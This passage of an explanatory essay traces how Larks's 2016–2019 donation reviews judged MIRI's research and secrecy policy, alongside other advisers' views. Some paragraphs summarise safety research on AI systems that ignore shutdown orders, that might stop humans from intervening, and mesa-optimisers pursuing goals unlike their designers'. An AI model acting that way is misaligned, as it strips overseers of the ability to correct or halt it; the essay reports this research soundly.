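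Before 2016, researchers had solved this only for very small lists. In one example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma, every strategy on the list cooperates until a certain round, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. The best response to these strategies is always on the list. But if one adds "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may no longer be on the list.

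*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) presents a list of strategies that includes every strategy a computer could follow as well as the best responses to the list itself. It uses an imaginary device called a reflective oracle, which answers whether a program's probability of outputting 1 is above a given value. The program can also consult the oracle, which could create a paradox if it asks whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0 and then does the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids this by answering at random, so that the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. The rules allow a random answer when the true probability equals the one in the question.

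Leike and colleagues also proved that a computer can approximate such an oracle to any accuracy, although nobody can tell when the approximation is good enough. A grain of truth is not always enough for agents to approach an equilibrium, in which none of them could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. If they don't know the rules of the game, a bad starting belief can convince them that trying anything new would be disastrous, so they never learn better. Agents do eventually approach an equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means repeatedly picking a possibility at random according to its probability and acting for a while as though it were true. This makes them explore.

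Larks found the mathematics impressive and the result useful, because AI systems will eventually have to think about other AI systems. But Larks gave MIRI only partial credit, since Leike had led the work from an Australian university. The same solution appears in Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016). However, the paper's central idea came from *Reflective Oracles* (2015), and *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) credits the original definition to Fallenstein, who was at MIRI, and colleagues. The 2016 review didn't count that earlier contribution because it considered only the previous twelve months. MIRI's share of this line of research was probably somewhat larger than the review implied.

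### Doubts about MIRI in 2016

Larks was less enthusiastic about MIRI's other papers from that year. Two were about logical uncertainty, and Larks spent little time on them because MIRI said *Logical Induction* had more or less superseded them. A third formalised the argument that an advanced AI would not leave humans alone by default. Larks liked it but thought it was too simple to build on. A fourth proposed a model of how human values develop from basic experiences such as pain and hunger, but Larks doubted that this approach would lead to the right model.

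In 2016 MIRI also announced that it would spend more of its time on machine learning, the approach behind most modern AI. Larks thought this might be a mistake because, although the work would be more directly relevant, mainstream researchers could also do it and it seemed to lie outside MIRI's expertise. Larks conceded that mainstream researchers had mostly not done it. The new direction was too recent to have produced anything to judge.

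In the review, Larks also worried about MIRI's reputation. Yudkowsky advised and partly owned Arbital, a start-up that published explanations of mathematics, and MIRI was paying him to write about AI risk for it. In the same year he published a short e-book that Larks found very funny, but also somewhat pornographic and not very related to AI. Larks thought all this probably did little to help MIRI be seen as a serious research institution. This mattered to Larks because reducing AI risk would largely depend on persuading other people to take it seriously.

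Larks also mentioned that a former employee had stolen money from MIRI in 2009, which MIRI had apparently recovered. But Larks didn't think donors should make much of this, because a reviewer is more likely to have heard about past problems at an organisation that is old or familiar.

### MIRI or FHI?

At the end of the 2016 review, Larks named the year's five most valuable papers. MIRI had produced two of them and part of a third. FHI had worked with the AI company DeepMind on another, about AI systems that people can safely interrupt. The fifth, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, surveyed practical problems in machine learning, and Larks called it arguably the best paper of the year. None of the organisations seeking donations had produced it.

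Larks was more confident that FHI's research would be useful, because it addressed the risk more directly. Larks thought it quite likely that AI would develop in a way that made MIRI's plans unworkable, for instance if building it only required adding enough layers to a neural network. But if MIRI was right about how AI would develop, its work was more vital than FHI's. It was also even harder to replace, and Larks believed that no one else would do it if MIRI didn't.

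Larks didn't put numbers on these factors, but an invented example shows how much such a choice can depend on a single estimate. Suppose FHI's work has a 60% chance of being relevant, would be worth 5 units if it is, and has a 30% chance of being done by someone else anyway. Its expected contribution is 0.6 × 5 × 0.7 = 2.1 units. Suppose MIRI's work has only a 20% chance of being relevant, but would be worth 20 units if it is and has a 10% chance of being done by someone else. Its expected contribution is 0.2 × 20 × 0.9 = 3.6 units, so MIRI looks much better. But if its chance of being relevant is 10%, its expected contribution falls to 1.8 units and FHI comes out ahead. Nobody in 2016 could have said with confidence whether 10% or 20% was closer to the truth.

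Larks, who published his decision in encoded form, chose to donate to both MIRI and FHI, "somewhat biased towards the former", and to give a smaller amount to GCRI.

One commenter asked why Larks was splitting the money. A small donor's gift hardly changes how much good the next dollar does, so the whole gift should normally go to whichever organisation seems best. The commenter suggested that Larks might be undecided and reluctant to leave either organisation out, or might expect so many readers to follow the recommendation that the favourite would start to run out of good uses for the money. GiveWell had divided its own recommendation that year for the second reason. Either explanation would be reasonable, but a reader who wanted to copy Larks would have needed to know whether the split reflected doubt about MIRI or only the size of Larks's audience.

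### The "down year"

The 2017 review covered six MIRI papers, and Larks thought half of them mainly explained older ideas. Garrabrant and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) uses the same requirement as *Logical Induction*, that no efficient trader should be able to exploit the reasoner's prices, and Larks described it as basically an easier version of that paper. The other two explanatory papers were about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Larks saw one as a new presentation of views MIRI had held for years, and found little new in the other. Larks thought clearer explanations were less impressive than new discoveries but still useful, especially as *Logical Induction* was "a little dense" (it runs to more than 120 pages).

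Larks discussed Critch's paper in the most detail of the remaining three. It considers two people with different beliefs who must agree on what a shared AI should do. If each judges the deal by their own current beliefs, the most efficient agreement has the AI give increasing weight over time to the person whose predictions come true. Larks found the paper neat but took its conclusion as a sign that something was wrong with the assumptions. A person who is mistaken about the world would presumably want the AI to learn the truth and use it to help them, instead of ignoring them from then on.

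A commenter replied that the agreement works like a bet. Suppose Alice is sure that the star system Alpha Centauri has more than ten planets and Bob is sure it has fewer. An AI that will serve whichever of them is right looks like an excellent deal to both, because each expects to win. The comparison makes the result much less surprising, but it doesn't fully answer Larks, since people who knew they might be wrong about many things might not want to bet the AI's help on being right.

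The second of these papers, by Ryan Carey, questioned the hope that an AI uncertain about what people want will let them switch it off. Carey gave examples in which the designers build in wrong assumptions about human values and the AI ignores the order to shut down. Larks shared the concern but found the examples odd, because the people in them press the wrong button less than 1% of the time, so the order ought to be very strong evidence that the AI should stop. Carey replied in the comments that this was more or less the point, since an AI can only learn about the possibilities its designers have allowed for, and more evidence won't help if the truth isn't among them. He admitted he could have presented this more clearly.

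The third paper presented Kosoy's alternative approach to logical uncertainty, which Larks thought seemed impressive but couldn't really follow. None of the six papers was the kind of major result that had led to the 2016 verdict. Larks was also sorry that Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote both *Logical Induction* and the grain-of-truth paper, had left MIRI.

Some of the earlier doubts had eased. MIRI's turn towards machine learning looked smaller than Larks had feared, since most of its publications were still work that nobody else would do. Arbital had failed, as Larks had expected, and Yudkowsky was spending less time on it. Larks also praised some of Yudkowsky's writing for general readers, including an essay arguing that there might be no clear warning before human-level AI.

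### Should unfinished work count?

When Larks asked MIRI for its main achievements of 2017, it pointed to a lot of work on agentfoundations.org, a website for discussing agent foundations research. Several of the posts there used topology, a branch of mathematics, to solve the problem of designing agents that can model each other in a stable way. Larks found the posts interesting but followed the usual rule of waiting for MIRI to write them up as papers.

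This decision greatly affected how productive MIRI's year looked. Judged by papers alone, MIRI had gone from three major results, one of them shared, to three new but lesser papers and three restatements, while its spending had risen slightly. Larks called this "something of a 'down year'", but acknowledged that anyone who gave the posts full credit would find MIRI much more productive and might conclude that its research was speeding up.

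Larks expected MIRI to object that academic publishing is very inefficient and that MIRI existed partly to do what universities couldn't. A researcher who spends three months turning a result into a polished paper has less time to find the next result. If the few people who could build on the result already read MIRI's website, the paper adds little to the research itself.

But Larks was asking only for papers that outsiders could assess, not for peer review, and warned that if MIRI continued this way, it might produce a lot of valuable work that was "increasingly illegible from the outside".

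The rule made sense for someone advising donors who couldn't judge the posts themselves, but it measured how much evidence of good research MIRI had given them, not how much good research it had done. Larks also wanted MIRI to make its research easier for outsiders to assess, yet gave it little credit for the three papers that did this for older results. An organisation that responded to both judgements would write up each new result clearly and only once. That is reasonable advice, but hard to follow when the result is as complicated as *Logical Induction*.

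### Open Philanthropy's grant

In 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, up from $500,000 the year before. It said it planned to provide about half of MIRI's budget. Larks discussed several ways this might affect a smaller donor's decision but did not settle on one.

Larks noted that Open Philanthropy had made the grant largely because one reviewer was impressed by *Logical Induction*, which was also a significant part of why Larks had recommended MIRI in 2016. The grant was therefore not evidence of a new achievement, and Larks did not count the paper again. The grant did give donors who couldn't follow the mathematics some reason to trust the paper, because another person who had examined it agreed about its quality.

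Open Philanthropy's plan to provide half the budget could also be seen as an offer to match other people's donations. If it always contributed as much as everyone else combined, a $1,000 donation would give MIRI $2,000 more to spend. Larks mentioned "clear game-theoretic problems" with this idea but didn't explain them. One is presumably that the grant was for a fixed amount, equal to $1.25 million a year, so an extra donation could attract more money only by affecting later grants. Another is that Open Philanthropy might increase its share if other donors gave too little. A small donor's $1,000 would then mostly save Open Philanthropy $1,000, and both would have a reason to wait for the other to give. Larks also reported that another $1 million in matching funds was available for donations to MIRI but not to other AI safety organisations, and thought it somewhat plausible that MIRI would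 not otherwise have received that money.

The last consideration, diminishing returns, was a reason not to donate to MIRI. An organisation usually funds its best projects first, so each extra dollar is likely to achieve less than the one before. MIRI planned to increase its spending to $3.5 million by 2019 to pay for new researchers and an engineering team. Donors who thought its returns fell as its budget grew by millions of dollars had reason to give elsewhere. Larks left readers to judge this for themselves. It was probably the most important of these questions for a small donor, because the grant had made MIRI's basic work much more secure.

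### The 2017 decision

Larks described 2017 as a tough year for donors outside the organisations. Some of the groups doing the best work already had plenty of money. CHAI wasn't looking for more, and FHI was not in the comparison. MIRI seemed to be doing a lot of good work, but without a paper like *Logical Induction*, that work was significantly harder for outsiders to judge than the year before. Larks now called donating to MIRI a "long-shot bet" that its view of how AI would develop was correct, but still considered MIRI basically irreplaceable if that view was right.

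Larks's decision in 2017, once decoded, was to donate significant amounts to MIRI and GCRI and much less to AI Impacts. GCRI's donation was larger than in 2016, mainly because it had produced so much on its small budget. Larks no longer expressed a preference between MIRI and the other main recipient.

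## What did the 2018 and 2019 reviews conclude once MIRI stopped publishing by default?

Larks did not donate to MIRI in 2018 or 2019, in both years mainly because Larks could not give "in good faith" to an organisation that disclosed so little. MIRI's policy of not publishing by default dates from November 2018, and under it MIRI could still publish more than the word "secret" suggests.

### What MIRI said it would withhold

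*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) announced on 22 November 2018 that MIRI had made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Its main stated reasons were that it wanted to work faster and feared that its ideas might help people build dangerous AI.

MIRI could still publish a result openly, or share it only with selected groups such as other closed safety teams. It could also publish late, and Soares warned of "potentially very long delays" because it can take a long time to see where an idea leads. Agent foundations research would continue alongside MIRI's newer projects. Soares mentioned a forthcoming paper on "tiling agents", which concerns whether an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He said it would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually".

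Soares was firmer about the newer projects. He described only their general themes and did not expect to release technical details any time soon. MIRI's staff were writing software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their ideas about alignment. They were also looking for a more transparent alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments. Soares added that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or MIRI's decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work. His description helped donors guess what the research was like, but not whether it was going well.

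MIRI (2017) said in its fundraiser that it was starting to explore new directions "while also continuing to push on our agent foundations agenda". Larks had understood that any secret research would mostly add to the existing public programme, and was surprised in 2018 to find that all of MIRI's programmes had become "essentially secret".

This was slightly stronger than what Soares had written, since he said "most" results, not all. But MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) said it had adopted the policy "for our research overall", so Larks was right that it went beyond the new projects. Under the earlier arrangement, a donor could have judged MIRI on its public programme and treated the secret work as a bonus. Now donors saw only the work MIRI chose to release, and they couldn't tell how much it resembled the rest.

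MIRI had withheld some things even before its new policy made not publishing the default. Larks knew of at least one case, in 2010, when it had decided not to publish something for similar reasons, and suspected that everyone had since forgotten about it. Soares quoted Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, recalling that MIRI had "tried paranoidly" to make sure *Logical Induction*, its best-known public result, wasn't dangerous before releasing it.

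Soares acknowledged that not publishing by default would mean less feedback from outside researchers, make recruitment harder, and make it harder for donors to judge whether MIRI's work was worth supporting. He expected MIRI to bear more or less the full loss in fundraising, but thought it could manage because money was less of a constraint than it had been.

### What MIRI published in 2018

Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from four online posts that Larks discussed. These posts mostly explained or defended ideas that MIRI already held.

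The most substantial work was *Embedded Agency*, a series by Garrabrant and his MIRI colleague Abram Demski about agents that are part of the world they act in. Soares listed four difficulties that follow from being part of that world in his own summary of the subject.

- There is no clear boundary between the agent and its environment. The agent's own choice is one of the facts it is reasoning about, which is how the agent in the five-and-ten problem ends up with the wrong note.
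- The agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't hold a complete model of the world in its head or work out every consequence of what it knows. Logical induction deals with part of this difficulty.
- The agent has to reason about itself. If it wants to improve itself or build a successor, it needs grounds for trusting reasoning at least as powerful as its own, and Löb's theorem gets in the way.
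- The agent is made of parts, which may work at cross purposes. A component that searches for good plans, for example, could end up pursuing a goal of its own.

MIRI's earlier papers had mostly dealt with these problems one at a time. A reader new to the field could easily have wondered what *Logical Induction*, a paper about assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, had to do with human survival. *Embedded Agency* presented the problems as consequences of one fact about real agents, so readers could see why the same people were working on all of them.

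Larks found *Embedded Agency* a very intuitive explanation, but thought it contained little that was new to anyone who had worked through MIRI's earlier, less accessible writing. This seems fair, because MIRI had been working on these problems since its first research agenda in 2014. But few people had done so. A reader who commented on the 2019 review had tried for years to understand MIRI's research, mostly in vain, until Garrabrant and Demski produced an explanation that more or less made sense. Larks had complained in 2017 that MIRI's work was becoming harder for outsiders to read, and *Embedded Agency* partly fixed that.

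A second post set out Yudkowsky's objections to a proposal by Paul Christiano, with Christiano's replies. In Christiano's scheme, a person answers hard questions by splitting them up among AI assistants. A new AI then learns to do what the whole team did and becomes the assistant in the next, more capable round. Yudkowsky doubted that combining assistants would preserve their good behaviour, and any loss would compound from round to round. For example, if each round kept 99% of whatever makes the assistants trustworthy, less than half would be left after seventy rounds. He also argued that some problems need one long chain of thought, so extra assistants working side by side wouldn't help, and that the scheme needed so much human input that it would be far too slow. Larks found the exchange interesting but not as clear as it could have been.

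The remaining two were shorter. Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* is a dialogue set in a world where people try to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's mechanics. He uses it to defend MIRI's habit of working on basic theory first. Larks enjoyed it but wasn't sure it would convince outsiders. Demski's *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* is about a reasoner that learns from proofs. A "troll" can manipulate some reasoners by choosing which true statements to prove to them first, and Demski explained a way of assigning probabilities that resists this. Larks thought Demski made the results very accessible.

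MIRI's researchers also contributed to papers that Larks discussed elsewhere in the review. Garrabrant was the second author of a paper that classified the ways a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Larks thought it brought some conceptual clarity but was not a deep mathematical result. Buck Shlegeris, one of MIRI's computer scientists, was the second of three authors on the paper in which Christiano's group at OpenAI first tested his proposal. Larks called that paper clearly very important. But Larks gave most of the credit for any joint paper to its first author, so neither paper counted for much in the assessment of MIRI.

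Larks also left other work unassessed. MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to half a dozen new posts on decision theory and on AI systems that only answer questions, though MIRI's staff did not write all of them. Larks counted Kosoy's work as MIRI's in both 2017 and 2019, but in 2018 listed Kosoy's long research agenda among work from elsewhere that Larks hadn't had time to review, remarking that it seemed worthwhile.

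"Essentially nothing" was therefore too harsh for everything MIRI had put out, but much more accurate for new results, which were what Larks mainly gave credit for. In a fundraising post from around that time, MIRI called its recent public results on agent foundations "relatively small" compared with two papers it had not yet released, including Soares's paper on tiling agents.

Larks attributed the lack of publications to the new policy. But MIRI announced the policy less than six weeks before the end of the year, so the policy can explain this only if MIRI's researchers were already following it. They probably were, at least in part, since Soares wrote that the approach had already proved helpful in practice. Some of the gap may also have had the same cause as the "down year" of 2017, when MIRI was still publishing normally but also had no major paper.

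### The decision not to donate in 2018

In the encoded decision at the end of the 2018 review, Larks explained having given to MIRI for many years because its work was groundbreaking and very hard to replace, and still held that view. But outsiders could no longer tell whether an organisation like MIRI had important secrets or had produced nothing worth publishing. Larks did not accuse MIRI of having produced nothing, and found the situation "very awkward", because donors who insist on seeing results may push researchers into releasing something dangerous.

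Larks gave two further reasons. MIRI already had a larger budget than any other organisation in the review, except perhaps FHI, and it had large reserves. MIRI estimated that it would spend about $4.8 million in 2019, not counting an office it was thinking of buying, and reported having enough reserves to cover about a year and a half of expenses.

These reasons can't have mattered much, since Larks gave money that year to CHAI, which Larks estimated had about two years of reserves. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because MIRI calculated its own and Larks calculated CHAI's. Multiplying each by the following year's budget gives about $7.2 million for MIRI and $6 million for CHAI, which is not a large difference. If MIRI had published a paper like *Logical Induction* in 2018, Larks would probably not have withheld the donation because of its reserves alone.

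Larks also turned down a chance to have a donation to MIRI matched. The offer came from a fund run by Raising for Effective Giving, a group that encourages professional poker players to donate. Larks generally disliked matching schemes for single charities, but thought this one looked genuine, meaning that MIRI would not have received the money otherwise.

### Why CHAI gained

Larks first reviewed CHAI in detail in 2018 and was impressed by the quality and amount of its work. Much of it dealt with how a machine could learn what people want by watching or asking them.

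In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, for example, the machine starts with a reward function, the formula its designers wrote to define success. Because they may have overlooked something, it treats the formula as a clue to what they want. It then works out what it is still unsure about and asks them questions chosen to reduce that uncertainty. Larks thought this was a very clever idea but would have liked more examples.

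Another CHAI paper responded to a problem that researchers at FHI had described. A person's behaviour could reveal their goals if they always acted sensibly, but people make mistakes. If a machine allows for every possible kind of mistake, any behaviour is compatible with any goal. Someone who walks into a wall might want to hit it, or might think it is a door. CHAI's researchers assumed that the mistakes come from false beliefs about how the world works. They first study a person doing a task with a known goal to learn what the person believes, then use those beliefs to work out what the person wants in a new task. They tried this on twelve people. Larks was pleased with the paper but noted that there may be no tasks for which people's goals are really known.

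CHAI also benefited from Rohin Shah's newsletter, which Larks called an excellent project, and from being exceptionally open about its finances. Larks thought it had more room for more funding than FHI, the obvious alternative. FHI had recently received $13.4 million from Open Philanthropy and had to fund a researcher's entire contract in advance.

CHAI's work was closer to mainstream machine learning than MIRI's, and so presumably easier to replace. Larks had favoured MIRI in 2017 largely because nobody else would do its research, so choosing CHAI was a real change in how Larks decided where to donate. Larks still believed that MIRI was irreplaceable, but no longer found this enough to justify a donation when there was so little recent work to go with it.

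GCRI also received money again. Larks compared it with CSER, which did similar work, and thought GCRI had arguably produced as much on a far smaller budget. Larks was torn about Ought, a San Francisco group testing ways to split hard questions into easier ones, but decided it needed the money slightly less than some others.

Usually, a researcher either has a job or doesn't, and donors pay in advance for uncertain results. Larks thought this was inefficient and planned instead to pay individual researchers for finished work. A donor who pays afterwards takes almost no risk of funding work that never appears, a risk Larks was now unwilling to take with MIRI.

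### What MIRI published in 2019

Larks posted the next review to the EA Forum on 19 December 2019. MIRI's public record looked better than the year before, mainly because of *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of whom were at FHI and OpenAI. MIRI had announced this paper during its 2018 fundraiser under the title "The Inner Alignment Problem".

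The paper is about machine learning systems that turn out to have goals of their own. Training searches through many versions of a program, repeatedly changing it in whatever direction earns a better score. Sometimes the resulting program also searches, considering possible actions and picking the one that best serves some objective. Hubinger and colleagues called such a program a mesa-optimiser. Its objective may differ from the one its designers used for scoring.

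Suppose engineers train a robot to find the exit in a series of mazes where every exit happens to be green. A robot that has learned to seek exits will score the same as one that has learned to seek green things. If the engineers then put the second robot in a maze with a green plant, it will use its skill at solving mazes to reach the plant. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans now use birth control.

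Hubinger and colleagues distinguished this failure from the more familiar one in which the designers choose the wrong score. They also described conditions that make mesa-optimisers more likely, such as training in varied environments. Larks called the paper excellent. The paper developed the fourth difficulty on Soares's list, that an agent's parts may work against each other, into a problem that researchers in ordinary machine learning could study.

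The other main item was Kosoy's paper on delegative reinforcement learning. A machine that learns by trial and error can make permanent mistakes. In Kosoy's design, the machine can hand decisions to a human adviser who avoids disastrous actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. She proved a limit on how much worse the machine would do than an ideal one. Larks found the proof hard to follow and wasn't sure how tight the limit would be in practice. Larks also pointed out that the design doesn't protect against a machine that tries to stop the human from intervening.

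Functional decision theory, MIRI's main proposal in decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs, including in someone else's prediction of the agent. Two academic philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, published criticisms of it. Larks thought most of their objections were mistaken, and counted this in MIRI's favour. But Larks was persuaded that MIRI's researchers had not properly understood the academic work they were criticising, and suspected that the new secrecy had made their isolation worse. Schwarz, who had refereed one of MIRI's papers for a journal that rejected it, argued that some philosophers' versions of a rival theory might already include MIRI's theory. MIRI could have learned this sooner through closer contact with philosophers.

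Larks also praised the workshops that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley training organisation, to introduce computer scientists to AI risk. The workshops had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere, though Larks had never attended one.

The policy affected some of MIRI's researchers much more than others. One wrote in the comments that their work at MIRI was public. Another, whose research MIRI funded, reported publishing the vast majority of it and said the policy had made no direct difference. The secrecy seems to have applied mainly to the newer projects, where MIRI was also doing most of its hiring. MIRI said it had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, including the well-known Haskell developer Edward Kmett, and expected to reach six to eight hires by the end of 2019.

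### Money and MIRI's account of its own progress

MIRI spent $6 million in 2019, a quarter more than it had estimated a year earlier. It planned to spend about $6.8 million in 2020 and had about $9.35 million in cash and pledges, enough for roughly 1.4 years.

Larks discussed two papers in MIRI's section of the review, so the crude cost per paper was about $3 million, more than nine times the 2017 figure. This is a very poor measure of how efficiently MIRI worked, because most of the money presumably paid for research that outsiders couldn't see. The increase shows how far the policy had undermined the reviews' basic method of comparing an organisation's papers with its spending.

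When an organisation publishes few papers, its own account of its year becomes a larger part of the evidence. MIRI reported that its progress in 2019 had been slower than expected. Larks gave this little weight, believing that such accounts mostly reflect an organisation's optimism or salesmanship.

A reader objected that a somewhat negative report was more believable than a glowing one, because an organisation that only wanted to impress donors would be unlikely to write a negative one. Another replied that Larks hadn't found the report worrying, but didn't think it was much evidence either way.

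The first reader had a point. Larks's argument works for comparisons between organisations, where a cheerful group may sound more successful than a gloomy one that has achieved more. It works less well for one organisation over time, since its temperament probably doesn't change much from year to year. MIRI had called 2018 "a great year" in which its research "continued apace". If the same people then said 2019 had been slow, the work had probably gone worse, or at least they believed it had. This wouldn't have helped MIRI's case for a donation, but it was one of the few pieces of information donors had about the secret work.

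### The 2019 decision

Larks's opinion of the policy had changed little since 2018, and the 2019 decision about MIRI nearly copied the previous one, repeating the sentence about good faith and lack of disclosure word for word. Only the secondary reasons differed, with Larks now mentioning MIRI's "quite large budget" but not its reserves. The omission was consistent with Larks's new view that a charity could reasonably hold about eighteen months of funding, slightly more than MIRI had.

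Larks planned to give to CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund. CHAI had about 2.2 years of reserves, even more than MIRI, and did a fair amount of work on near-term problems. Larks chose it anyway because small donors had few ways to fund technical safety research. Larks had ruled out MIRI and was not convinced that FHI needed more money, and OpenAI and DeepMind didn't need small donations. CHAI and Ought were among the few options left.

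Choosing the Long-Term Future Fund was a bigger departure for Larks, who in 2018 had declined to give through the Future of Life Institute's grants programme, preferring to judge recipients directly. By 2019 the fund had new managers who explained their grants at length and supported small projects that individual donors couldn't easily find. Larks didn't agree with all their choices but was now willing to let them allocate part of the money.

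Larks's treatment of two smaller groups helps explain the refusal to fund MIRI. GCRI had hired a second full-time employee but published less than before, which it attributed partly to timing and partly to a new emphasis on quality. Larks donated to it in case the timing explanation was true, but wanted to see more the following year. AI Impacts said most of its 2019 work had gone into projects it hadn't yet published, and Larks decided to wait for the results before donating.

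Larks made some allowance for missing papers, but only where they were likely to appear. GCRI's explanation could be checked within a year, and AI Impacts could expect another look once it finished its larger projects. MIRI had given no date by which donors could judge most of its research, and had said some delays might be very long. Larks admired *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but it didn't solve this problem because it wasn't a sample of the work that most needed explaining. The paper on tiling agents might have helped a little, but Larks's review didn't include it, a year after Soares had promised it.

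| Review | Main MIRI output credited | Main doubt about MIRI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | *Logical Induction*; Critch's paper on programs that cooperate by proof; part of the credit for the grain-of-truth result | Whether AI would develop in a way that made the work relevant; the planned move towards machine learning | Donate to MIRI and FHI, with somewhat more for MIRI; a smaller amount to GCRI |
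| 2017 | Three new but lesser papers, by Critch, Carey and Kosoy; three papers explaining older ideas | No major paper, and work that was harder to judge from outside; Larks called it a "long-shot bet" | Significant amounts to MIRI and GCRI; much less to AI Impacts |
| 2018 | *Embedded Agency* and three other explanatory posts | Nondisclosure by default; secondarily, a large budget and reserves | Nothing to MIRI; donations to CHAI and GCRI, with payments to individual researchers planned |
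| 2019 | *Risks from Learned Optimization*; Kosoy's paper on learning with a human adviser | Nondisclosure by default; secondarily, a large budget | Nothing to MIRI; donations planned to CHAI, GCRI, Ought and the Long-Term Future Fund |

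## What did other donation advisers say about MIRI?

Most donation advisers other than Larks who wrote publicly about MIRI in these years thought it was a reasonable place to give, usually because it needed money or did something unusual, and rarely because its research had convinced them.

### Cotton-Barratt's case for donating

Owen Cotton-Barratt gave to MIRI for the first time in 2016. He was still not convinced that its research agenda was what AI safety needed, but he wasn't convinced by any other group's agenda either. His opinion of MIRI's approach had, by his own account, barely changed, but the rest of the field had changed a great deal.

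Two or three years earlier, Cotton-Barratt had thought the urgent task was to involve mainstream AI researchers and build an academic field around safety. MIRI was badly placed to do this, and he thought its abstract work could wait. By 2016 other groups were building that field quickly, so he expected MIRI's kind of work to become a much smaller share of the total. He wanted researchers to pursue several approaches at once, because nobody understood the problem well enough to commit to one, so an extra dollar for MIRI looked more valuable than before. He also expected demand for safety work on short-term problems to grow as AI improved, so charitable money would have more influence over long-term questions.

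His other main reason was that the newer work needed people more than money. MIRI had been developing potential recruits and had just missed a fundraising target, so a donation would probably affect how much research it did the following year. Cotton-Barratt guessed that this favoured MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 when deciding where to send money rather than researchers, though he was quite unsure of the number.

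To take an invented example, suppose a researcher at MIRI does only a fifth as much good as the same person would at a group closer to mainstream machine learning. With a factor of 5, a dollar to MIRI does as much good as a dollar to the other group (0.2 × 5 = 1), and with a factor of 20, it does four times as much. A person could therefore recommend donating to MIRI while advising most researchers to work elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt probably didn't apply the funding argument this literally, since he called it significant but not overwhelming. Still, it meant that his donation was only weak evidence about the quality of MIRI's research.

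He also had some evidence about that from about three years of conversations with MIRI's researchers and from reading a fraction of their papers. They had failed to explain some of their ideas to him, which lowered his confidence because he thought correct ideas tended to be easier to explain. But he had once considered decision theory more or less irrelevant to AI safety, and after trying for more than a year, they had changed his mind. He concluded that they were sometimes right about important things before they could say why. That is a fair conclusion, though one success doesn't show how many of MIRI's other unexplained intuitions are right.

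Cotton-Barratt also considered why the donation might be a mistake. Refusing to donate might have pushed MIRI to rethink its priorities, but he thought MIRI was already moving in a good direction and that it was more cooperative to give the money and state his concerns. MIRI might also have hired people who would otherwise have done something more important in AI safety. He thought this was less of a problem because many of its researchers lacked the background for machine learning work. He would have liked more people to work on Paul Christiano's proposals, but didn't know how to fund that directly.

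As Larks complained, none of this helped much with the choice between MIRI and FHI. Cotton-Barratt did write that he was fairly happy to prefer MIRI to any other technical safety work he knew of, which taken literally includes FHI's. But he didn't discuss FHI's research, and he was wary of bias towards his employers. He had previously supported CEA by taking a lower salary from it, which saved tax, but in 2016 he decided that avoiding bias mattered more than the tax saving.

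### His dispute with Open Philanthropy's reviewers

Cotton-Barratt agreed with much of Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment of MIRI, but called one sentence "bemusingly unfair". That sentence compared the papers under review to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. He knew many mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that MIRI's output matched that of some of the most talented. He thought the wording suggested a much lower standard.

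He also suspected that the reviewers had paid too much attention to how hard the theorems were to prove. He argued that much of the work in a new field is turning a vague problem into a mathematical one, which may then be easy to solve. He was impressed by MIRI's attempt to give game theory a new foundation through its research on reflective oracles, which led to the grain-of-truth result. Open Philanthropy had not included the paper on that result in its review, and he suggested that this was perhaps because one of the paper's authors was also one of the advisers.

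Jacob Steinhardt, a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy and one of the reviewers, replied in the comments that they had cared a lot about whether MIRI was building useful theories, and quoted from the reviews to show this. One reviewer of a paper on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements thought one of its requirements, that the probability of any fixed statement eventually converge, was clearly desirable. The paper made a similar requirement for sequences in which each statement implies the next. An invented example is a sequence that begins "this program stops within ten steps" and "this program stops within twenty steps". The reviewer couldn't see why anyone should care about such sequences, and complained that the paper didn't discuss how much computation would be needed.

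The other review concerned a paper on learning to make predictions when the correct answers arrive late. The reviewer asked why delays should matter in the long run if a program always predicts the same kind of calculation. If it predicts several kinds, the reviewer objected, it needs a way to tell them apart, and MIRI's set-up gave it no information except timing. Both objections are to the choice of problem, so they rebut the charge that the reviewers were interested only in difficult proofs.

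Cotton-Barratt admitted that his research was not quite complete. He and Open Philanthropy still disagreed about what to infer when researchers can't explain the value of their work. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, whereas he thought Open Philanthropy suspected that there might not be much value to explain. Steinhardt's examples don't resolve this disagreement, because when a reviewer can't see the point of a definition, the weakness may be in the research or only in the writing.

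The two sides were also judging somewhat different work. The papers in Steinhardt's examples appear to be the two that *Logical Induction* had more or less replaced, so donors who read the assessment that December were reading criticism of work MIRI had largely moved on from.

### Was MIRI explaining itself well enough?

Anna Salamon, the MIRI board member, argued in the same discussion that outsiders should expect good research in a young field to stay unclear for years. She thought AI safety had not yet produced any work whose value everyone in the field recognised. She favoured putting a lot of effort into explaining research already under way, and guessed that MIRI spent about half its research effort on this. She was more doubtful about choosing research because it would be easy to explain, since that could keep people from the questions they considered most important.

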